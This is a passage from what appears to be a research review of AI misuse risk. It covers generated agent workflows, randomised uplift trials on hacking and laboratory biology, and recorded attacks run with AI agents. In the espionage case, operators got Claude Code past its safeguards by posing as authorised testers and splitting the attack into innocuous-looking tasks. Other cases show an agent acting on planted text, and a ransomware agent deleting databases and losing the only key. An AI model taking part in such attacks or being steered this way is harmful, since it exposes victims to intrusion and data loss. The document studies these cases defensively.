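Even with a perfect plan, people could still lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. Another of Schneier's readers remarked that libraries already hold good information about poisons, but most people could not turn it into action. Software can capture some practical know-how when the work takes place on a computer. *WISE-Flow* does this for customer service by comparing records of successful and failed sessions to work out what must happen before each action. With workflows drawn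 from earlier attempts at the same tasks, an agent completed 85% of them without trial and error, up from 60%. The workflows were less useful when built from conversations alone, without error messages and other feedback from the software. Laboratory work rarely leaves a record as complete as one that includes this feedback.

A workflow cannot supply restricted materials, a laboratory or a job inside the target organisation. Lacking these is a serious obstacle to making a weapon but matters much less for online fraud. The argument that automation makes harm easier is therefore strongest for crimes that take place entirely on computers.

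Motive may be scarcer than skill. Schneier notes that doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know where to place explosives, yet few of them do either. He credits their long training, which teaches professional ethics along with the skill. A reader added that teachers fail students who seem dangerous, and that years of study put off impulsive people. If they are right, AI would let people acquire the ability without the ethical training or the screening. Another reader replied that anyone determined to kill can already find a way. The disagreement depends on how many people would do serious harm if they had the skill, and neither side offers an estimate.

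### Novices or experts

Much of the concern about AI misuse involves novices, partly because there are so many of them. Suppose a country of 100 million people has 100,000 experts in some dangerous field, and one person in a million, expert or not, wants to cause mass harm. On average, about 100 novices and 0.1 experts would want to do so. If an expert would succeed half the time, the novices would pose the greater total risk once each had more than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success.

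The opposing argument is that experts will benefit first. They know what to ask, they can recognise a wrong answer, and they may need help with only a few steps. Some of the best-known attackers had advanced training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, included trained scientists, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. If companies wait for novices to succeed before adding safeguards, experts may have had the same help for some time.

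The hypothetical ten-step task shows why experts might gain more than novices. Suppose an expert succeeds 99% of the time at eight of the steps and 70% of the time at the other two. The expert's overall chance of success is 45%, and a workflow that retries the two difficult steps up to twice each raises it to 87%. A novice who succeeds 70% of the time at every step has an overall chance of 3%. A workflow that allows the same number of retries at every step, but detects only half of the failures, raises that to 14%. If the workflow detected every failure, the novice's chance would rise to 76%, a larger gain than the expert's.

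Whether novices or experts benefit more depends partly on how well the software can check its own work. Schneier expects AI systems to do better in the hands of skilled attackers, even as the systems need less direction. Tests on experts would give earlier warning of severe harm, while tests on novices would better show whether the number of possible attackers is growing.

### What workflow researchers say about misuse

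Papers on generated workflows differ widely in how they treat misuse. On the NeurIPS checklist, researchers state whether their paper discusses harmful effects on society, and under its guidelines they should point out any direct path to a harmful use. *FlowSteer* answers yes and refers to an appendix, but the appendix describes only useful applications. *HierFlow* answers no, with the explanation that it is primarily technical. *FlowMAS* (2026) describes itself as foundational research with no particular application and states under safeguards that it "poses no such risks". Yet it reports training its workflow designer in 39 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, so individuals as well as companies could use the method.

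Other researchers acknowledge the possibility in general terms. *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows* (2026) concedes that techniques for making agents more controllable could in theory improve malicious workflows. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) warns that strong multi-agent systems may solve tasks beyond the reach of current AI, which would be a risk in the hands of a malicious user. *RewardFlow* (2026) says that its more efficient method of training agents could enable harmful automation, and calls for task-specific permission controls, monitoring and safety evaluation before real-world deployment.

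*WISE-Flow* and *Multi-Agent Computer Use* are more specific. *WISE-Flow* warns of large-scale abuse and unauthorised automation in sensitive systems. It recommends adding confirmation steps and removing sensitive details from the records used to build workflows. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* names phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or other private information), spam and manipulation as risks. It recommends restricting what agents can do, requiring human approval for irreversible or high-impact actions, and monitoring continuously for abnormal behaviour.

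The difference may come from what each system does. *FlowSteer*, *HierFlow* and *FlowMAS* were built around coding problems and questions with known answers, where misuse is easy to overlook. The agents in *Multi-Agent Computer Use* operate websites and desktop programs, and *WISE-Flow* is for agents that act on customers' requests. But these are only a few papers, and none of the statements reports testing whether a workflow helped someone do harm or whether the proposed safeguards would have prevented it.

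Koh and colleagues explain that a safety check could run whenever their manager model divides up the task, revises the plan, passes files between agents or assembles the result. It could reject a subtask that visits a forbidden website, or require confirmation before an agent deletes a file. Because the manager has the whole plan, such checks could catch harm that isn't visible in any single request. However, the researchers have released their code, so people who run their own copy could remove the checks. They would not need a commercial model either. On the long web tasks, the system completed 34% with Claude Opus 4.6 as manager and 32% with the open-weight model as both the manager and the agents.

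## Experiments measuring how much AI helps people without expertise

To test whether AI makes harmful tasks easier, researchers have given untrained people hacking exercises and laboratory work, with and without an AI model. The results range from no measurable benefit to a more than threefold gain in accuracy. Nearly all the participants used models released in 2025 or earlier, and most consulted a chatbot instead of handing the task to an agent.

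### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign each participant to a group that can use AI or to a control group that has only the internet and other ordinary tools. Both groups attempt the same task, and the researchers compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average. If participants chose their own group, those who picked AI might already be better with computers, so their success would be weak evidence that AI had helped.

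Researchers cannot ask volunteers to attack a real hospital, so they use proxy tasks, such as breaking into practice computers or growing harmless cells. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that results on a proxy do not always predict performance on the real task. They suggest first checking that a proxy predicts performance on other, similar tasks.

They also recommend at least three conditions: people working without AI, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. Comparing the first and third gives the uplift ratio. The second makes it possible to calculate a synergy ratio,

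$$S = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\max(\text{H}, \text{AI})}$$

where HAI is the performance of people with AI, H is that of people without it, and AI is that of the system alone. A value above 1 means that the combination did better than either could separately. In the invented market-report example, the workflow had an uplift ratio of 5 over a search engine, because 40 of 100 people succeeded with it. If the workflow running alone succeeded 60 times in 100, the synergy ratio would be only 0.67. The workflow would help people enormously, but it would do better without them.

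A trial can also miss a real effect because too few people took part or too few succeeded. Its statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a power of at least 95% for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. This is stricter than usual in behavioural science, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. For the same reason, they advise against treating a statistically insignificant result as proof of safety. To show that a model adds little, a researcher should set a limit in advance and test whether the effect falls below it.

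### Two trials of hacking exercises

The larger of two trials on cyberattacks ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned it from the research organisation RAND, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 157 participants were either novices or people with some technical background. They attempted three attack chains, each a series of challenges leading to the complete takeover of a practice system. Half of the participants could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

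AI made little measurable difference to how many people completed a whole chain, and almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without it. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants did so 1.4 times faster. None of these differences was statistically significant.

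The gap between 18 and 5 points is weak evidence that novices gain most. Splitting 157 people evenly by skill and access to AI would make four groups of about 39. With groups of that size, the margin of error could be as much as 22 points on each uplift figure and 31 points on the difference between them.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the models gave people some basic skills or the motivation to keep going.

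The second trial, *Script Kiddie Uplift* by Che, Poveda and colleagues, recruited 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at eight tasks that a low-skilled attacker might realistically try. Experts had divided each task into steps and checked that it was feasible. Some participants could use code written by AI models from mid-2025, while others had only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

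The researchers then estimated the effect separately for each task and combined the estimates. Overall, a randomly chosen person with AI code had a 59% chance of getting further than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result was not statistically significant, which Che and colleagues attribute to having only eight tasks. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that AI code helped with these exercises, but weaker evidence that it helps beginners hack in general.

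Among people who attempted tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. This fits the idea that AI helps the least skilled most. But some of the improvement may be chance, since people who do badly once often do better the next time without help.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Physical laboratory work is a harder test, because a model cannot do it for the user. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped biology laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main result depended on three of them: keeping human cells alive,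 assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus used in research.

Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. All of them had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups. The control group's laptops blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

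Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Outside experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey, which included 17 virologists and 30 biosecurity specialists, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Even if ten people with AI had finished, twice as many as in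 the control group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

The trial makes very large effects unlikely. A fivefold uplift, the example Vaccaro and colleagues use, is well outside the interval. But a doubling could still matter if many people were trying.

AI appeared to help more with partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

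Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavy AI users did no better at growing cells than light users. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

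### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the result is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) offers another. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at a decision in the DNA task that people could make entirely on a computer: which of the supplied materials to combine, and by what method.

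Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, according to the notebooks, and another four used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. The original count had suggested that people failed because of poor hands-on skill, since 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones.

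Better advice might not have raised the others' success rate to 41%, because people who chose correctly may have been more careful in everything they did. Still, wrong answers from the models seem to have caused some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better, and novices are likely to ask such questions.

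Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that biosecurity specialists rely too much on inexperience to stop misuse. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But very few novices completed the whole sequence, and even that rate may overstate their ability, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work.

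Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller experiment, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with experience of this kind of work, to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five who used ChatGPT o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. This is weak evidence that AI helped, because a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time even if AI made no difference.

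Participants could then try again, and four of the five with AI eventually succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the control group, but its description of the attempts adds up to two. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. The researchers concluded that such studies should concentrate on observing how people use AI instead of pursuing statistical significance. For example, they saw an earlier version of ChatGPT, which could see and speak, repeatedly tell volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

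### Biology on a computer

The largest gains came from a study with no laboratory work, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Biology novices worked on eight sets of problems, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each, either with or without AI. Those with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

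The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is unlikely to explain the result, but the small sample limits how far it applies to other people.

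Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets for which the researchers had expert scores. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices with AI scored 28%, experts 22%, and novices without AI 5%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

AI made no clear difference on one set of tasks, where novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. The researchers had given everyone a published paper containing much of the necessary information. They suspect this removed the difficult part, which was finding that information.

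### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted. In a hypothetical five-step task, a novice has a 50% chance of completing each step. If AI raises the chance for the first step to 90% but doesn't help with the rest, the expected number of steps completed before the first failure rises from 0.97 to 1.74, while the chance of finishing the task rises only from 3.1% to 5.6%. In a trial with 75 people in each group, about two would finish without AI and four with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

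The real trials fit this pattern. Che and colleagues counted steps and found that people with AI completed nearly one more than people without it. Aguirre and colleagues counted complete attack chains and found little benefit from AI, although it helped at the start. Hong and colleagues measured both, and AI appeared to help only with partial progress. Extra progress does no harm if the attack still fails, but it can show where people get stuck. If a later model helps them past that obstacle, many more might finish.

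The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure. This appears consistent with the review, since writing a plan is much closer to answering a question than to doing laboratory work.

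Whether people work on a computer or in a laboratory does not fully explain these results. Most people failed to finish RAND's attack chains, which were entirely computer-based, and some failures in the laboratory trial began with a decision made on a computer. The number of steps that must all succeed may matter as much as where the work takes place. The computer-based biology study included some long tasks, but many of its problems were single questions, where a wrong answer to one did not affect the next.

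Statistical power explains more of the difference. Zhang and colleagues collected many answers from each of their ten non-scientists, while the laboratory trial's main result depended on nine people who finished. A non-significant result from a trial like that doesn't rule out an effect that a study like Zhang and colleagues' would detect.

Refusals may have reduced the effect in RAND's trial. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial had no group using models that never refused, so the effect of refusals on the success rate is unknown. Refusals are a less likely explanation for the laboratory result, because the companies had switched off their safety classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

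In the computer-based biology study, 89.6% of the people with AI gave no indication of trouble getting past safeguards, though some may have had trouble without mentioning it. Che and colleagues tested refusals directly by sending requests to ten models. The models rarely refused to help with the individual steps of an attack, even when they identified the safety concern in a separate evaluation. Both results suggest that refusals were a minor obstacle in 2025, at least for tasks of this kind.

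### When the model does better alone

In the computer-based biology study, AI models working alone often outscored the people using them. The table shows scores out of 100 on four of the problem sets. The AI-alone scores are the best model's, except on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, where the score is an average of several models.

| Problem set | AI alone | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
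| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49.2 | 25.3 |
| LAB-Bench | 60.5 | 42.2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.1 | 27.8 |

On the molecular biology test, novices using AI models scored about half as well as the best model alone (a synergy ratio of about 0.5). Part of the gap arises because the best model was chosen after the results were known, which a novice could not do. But novices also seem to have rejected good advice. Most tried to verify what the models told them, about half expressed uncertainty when the models disagreed, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

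Novices did score higher than the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. Zhang and colleagues think going back and forth with a model helps with open-ended problems. The higher scores could instead have come from looking up questions, since a few participants found some of them posted online and the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early.

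If people lower the score by overruling the model's correct answers, a workflow that passes each answer straight to the next step could score higher without them. But it would also pass on any mistakes a person would have caught. Which effect is larger depends on how often the model is right, and models have improved a great deal since these trials began.

The best evidence on this point comes from a later RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). It gave the challenges from the first trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent chose and carried out its own steps. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for a total of less than $20. The human participants in the first trial had eight hours, and almost none solved the harder challenges, even with a chatbot.

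The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and apart from writing them, the researchers only provided minimal supervision when a process stopped responding. The test was therefore close to the AI-alone condition that the first trial lacked. It shows that the first trial's small effects apply to people using chatbots in 2025 and can't be used to predict what an agent could do on the same systems a few months later.

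However, the later testing used newer models, which worked as agents instead of answering questions. Without a test of the old models as agents, or the new ones as chatbots, we can't tell how much each change contributed. In at least one case, a model also benefited from progress that a different model had already made on the same system, so not every success was independent.

The practice systems also had known weaknesses and nobody defending them. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents in more realistic environments, where they scored much lower. Even with a hint about where a website was vulnerable, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on the first attempt in about 25% of the web tasks, Qwen-3.7-Max in 26%, and two other models in 13%. Someone willing to attack many poorly maintained systems might accept that failure rate more readily than someone who needs to break into a particular one.

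In biology, agents can now do much of the computer work that troubled the novices. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives agents research software and practical tasks in molecular biology, and the agents matched or exceeded the experts they were compared with. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* tested more recent models and found that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. Two models scored perfectly on one of these tasks, which was to write a program for a laboratory robot. Robots could eventually do some of the work that requires skilled hands, but only for people who have access to them.

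### What the trials have not tested

None of these trials measured how well untrained people do when directing a current agent. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now complete the hacking challenges. That is plausible, since their prompts required no expertise, but no novices took part. A beginner might give the agent a confused goal, stop it too early or fail to notice that it was stuck. In the computer-based biology study, people did worse than the models they were using, so an agent's success working alone does not show how well a novice would do with it.

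The trials provide even less evidence about generated workflows, because none of them compared people using the same model with and without one. Che and colleagues came closest by using tasks already divided into steps, with code for carrying them out, but experts had designed the steps and a person had to complete them. A system that plans the whole task, runs it and fixes its own failures could provide much more uplift than any of these trials found. The uplift could also be small for tasks that a single agent already handles well.

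Developers release new models faster than researchers can test them. One of the laboratory trial's researchers wrote in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that four leading models came out while the trial was running. The researcher also warns that trials may underestimate what a model can do in the real world, since people take time to learn how to use it and other developers may need months to build tools around it. These tools include generated workflows.

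Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift between trials from a new model's scores on standard tests. In the laboratory trial, participants with AI could use o3, among other models. It had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions about solving problems in their own specialties, yet these participants finished no more often than those without AI. A prediction based on that score would have been badly wrong, though the method might work better once researchers have run enough trials to calibrate it.

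A newer pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program, which adapts an AI model to a new use. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The task was harmless and there was no group without AI, so the pilot cannot show whether either model would help a criminal. But it does measure how much a new model adds to an existing one, which suggests a way for studies to keep up with new releases.

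The same design could compare a chatbot, an agent and a generated workflow, all running on the same model, without costing much more than an ordinary trial. The laboratory study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, but most of its expenses were fixed. According to the METR post, adding another model would have been straightforward once the participants were in place. Adding a workflow would take more preparation, because someone would have to build it and make sure it could not act outside the test.

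## Recorded attacks that used automated workflows

Criminals and state-backed hackers have used automated workflows to break into computers and to steal and destroy data. Unlike the trials, these cases involve real attackers and victims, but they have no control group, so it is unclear how well the same attackers would have done without the software. The cases differ in how much of the attack an AI system planned.

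### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

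An operator entered a target, and Claude divided the attack into small technical tasks for other copies of Claude. These agents mapped the target's systems, found and tested weaknesses, collected passwords, and sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence. They also kept notes so a different operator could take over or an interrupted attack could resume. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs, and the group built the software that connected them.

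People chose the targets and approved the move from examining a system to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of data to take. MSSP Alert, a trade news site, reported four to six such decisions for each attempted intrusion.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but does not say how it measured work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Measured by time, the human share would be 1% to 14%, but the person's role was more important than that share suggests because they decided whether to attack.

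Claude made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The operators got Claude to take part by posing as security professionals doing authorised tests, and each small task looked legitimate on its own. The sustained activity eventually led to detection, and over the next ten days Anthropic traced the operation, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. It has not named the victims or said how much data the group stole.

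Anthropic concludes that the barriers to sophisticated attacks have fallen substantially and that less experienced groups could potentially carry out attacks like this one. The case supports the first conclusion better than the second, because the attackers had built their own software and were, according to Anthropic, well resourced and professionally coordinated. AI saved these experts a great deal of labour, but the case does not show that novices could use it to carry out a similar attack.

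### Malware sent through n8n

Businesses use n8n, a workflow platform, to connect email, spreadsheets, AI models and other software. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that attackers abused n8n in emails sent between October 2025 and March 2026.

In one campaign, attackers emailed a link to what looked like a shared document. Clicking the link started a workflow on n8n, which displayed a web page offering a download. The downloaded file installed an altered version of a remote-support program, which gave the attackers continuing access to the computer. Other workflows recorded who had opened an email.

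Talos does not describe an AI model planning these attacks or choosing any of their steps. The workflows appear to have followed a sequence that a person laid out in advance, so they were automated but not generated by AI. n8n workflows can include AI models, but that does not mean the attackers used them.

Talos discovered the abuse by examining emails and does not report how many recipients installed the malware. It found that emails containing this type of n8n link were 686% more common in March 2026 than in January 2025. Talos attributes only part of this increase to abuse, and legitimate use of the platform may also have grown.

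### Ransomware that lost its own key

Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what the security firm Sysdig considers the first complete extortion operation driven by a language model. The attack took place in late June 2026, and Sysdig published its findings on 1 July. Alger (2026) had reported an earlier Sysdig case in May, in which an agent took over after the initial break-in and copied the contents of a database.

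In the June attack, the agent got in through a known flaw in an internet-facing server for building AI applications. It searched the server for passwords, copied its database and explored the network around it. It then attacked a second server, which held a business's working databases. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and began deleting whole databases. Sysdig counted more than 600 separate pieces of code. When a login failed, the agent had a working fix 31 seconds later.

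The agent displayed the encryption key once but never saved it or sent it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying the ransom. The payment address was a standard example from Bitcoin documentation. Sysdig could not tell whether the model had reproduced it from its training data or the operator controlled it. If the model had reproduced it, any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

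The agent carried on after discarding a key because, unlike a failed login, this returned no error for it to act on. Losing the key made the attack less profitable for the criminal but more harmful to the victim.

Clark mentions that the agent read and acted on text planted on the target. This suggests that Sysdig was watching a decoy, though the company describes the first server only as compromised. Sysdig reconstructed the attack on the second server from material captured on the first.

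There is good evidence that a language model wrote and ran the code. The code contained explanations of its purpose, as model-written code often does, and the agent corrected specific errors faster than a person could have. It is less clear who planned the operation, because Sysdig never saw the operator's instructions to the agent. Clark told CyberScoop, in *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, that a person had chosen the victim and set up the attackers' servers. A person had probably also obtained the database password in an earlier break-in.

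### CyberStrikeAI and the attacks on Japan

In October 2026, researchers at TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, examined three servers that attackers had left exposed. The servers held the attackers' tools, target lists, results and logs. Trend Micro published the findings in Japanese on 23 October as *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), meaning "Not only Artex". The Hacker News also reported them in *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

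One server ran CyberStrikeAI, an open-source program for penetration testing, in which security professionals try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The program divided every stage of the work among 44 agents, from finding vulnerable systems to stealing data and writing reports. In a short period it probed at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, and produced a report on each in the same format. TrendAI does not say that the attackers stole data from all 19.

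On the second server, a person led the attack and used a language model to speed up planning and develop tools. The attacker found a mapping server that still had its default password and, over 24 days in August and September, stole land and business records, passwords and email data. The third server belonged to an experienced operator who had run at least six campaigns since January and used AI only to develop tools and scripts.

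The clearest report of theft therefore comes from the attack led by a person, not from the one that used 44 agents. But the three operations had different targets and goals, so they don't allow a fair comparison of methods. TrendAI found no evidence that they shared an operator, and it does not know which AI models the attackers used.

### Artex and the European Commission

Artex is another open-source penetration-testing system that attackers have adopted. GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, in *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026), reports finding it on a server used to attack about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same industry. The records of a break-in had already led the firm to suspect that the attackers used AI, and its examination of their server supported this. It also found six other servers used for AI attacks, mostly on Japanese companies. The US security firm CrowdStrike had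 linked Artex to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that began in late September.

eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) mentions eight firms that had disclosed breaches. By mid-November, a Japan-led investigation had found about 1,000 servers worldwide that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks since October, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). Most hosted Artex or similar tools. This is not a count of attackers or victims, since one attacker can rent many servers and each server can attack many organisations.

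The best-known victim is the European Commission, which detected the first signs of an attack on 22 October and confirmed it on 19 November, after Politico had reported it. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). Some of the disruption occurred because the Commission took several services offline as a precaution. Its investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand, but the investigation was still open.

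*European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the attack an "AI-generated cybercampaign". Regnier did not name the tool. An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had linked the attack to Artex, according to *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The attackers remain unidentified, and the Commission has not explained which steps the software carried out. The case is good evidence that AI-assisted attacks can disrupt a major institution, but it does not show how much of the work the attackers did themselves.

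CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, described attackers who changed business records and then used legitimate payment systems to make unauthorised transfers. In one campaign, AI agents cut the time between the break-in and the final harm from days to a few hours, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). CERT-In did not disclose the total loss, but India's cybercrime centre has said that AI-driven attacks on financial firms led to unauthorised transactions worth tens of millions of rupees.

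### What Google and the NCSC concluded

Google's threat intelligence group reported in September 2026 that the attackers quickest to adopt new methods were beginning to move from basic prompts to agentic workflows, as it recalled in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026). According to CyberInsider, a criminal in one of the group's September cases used a multi-agent system to build and launch a large password-theft operation in less than six hours. By 16 November, the group judged in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that this activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

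*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), an assessment published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November, reports a marked rise since September in attacks that use what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks. These programs coordinate AI agents to attack computer systems, and many began as tools for authorised security testing. Artex was getting the most attention, and the NCSC named five others.

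Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found these frameworks work faster than human attackers who don't use them, search more exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. It attributed the low cost largely to freely available frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. But it said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker couldn't already obtain. Basic security measures would have prevented nearly every attack it had seen.

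This sounds more reassuring than Google's assessment in September, which Townsend (2026) reported under the headline *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. But the NCSC also said the frameworks provided "an uplift in capability". The two statements are compatible if the uplift is in speed and volume, because attackers could then find more vulnerable systems without having any new way to break into them.

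On 1 December, the NCSC warned more urgently in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models, the most advanced available, changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The November finding of no new capability described tools that attackers were already using, and it may not hold once attackers have models as capable as today's best.

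Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one incident, a case of illicitly copying a model's abilities, involved Claude Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models. Much of the recorded harm therefore came from attackers using weaker models than those now available.

### Who planned the attacks

These attacks were all automated to some degree, but software did not necessarily plan them, as it would in a generated workflow. A fixed script follows steps that a person chose in advance, and an agent directed by a person carries out individual tasks and waits for further instructions. The main cases do not fit neatly into these categories.

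| Case | Who chose the steps | What people did | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | People set the phases, and Claude chose many steps within them | Chose targets and approved major decisions | A handful of intrusions, with stolen data |
| n8n abuse | People, in advance | Set up the workflows | Malware delivered, number of victims unknown |
| June 2026 ransomware | Apparently the agent, but its instructions are unknown | Chose the victim, set up servers and probably supplied a password | Encrypted records and deleted databases |
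| CyberStrikeAI | The platform and its 44 agents, in a repeatable process | Set up the operation | At least 19 organisations probed |
| European Commission | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | More than ten days of disruption |

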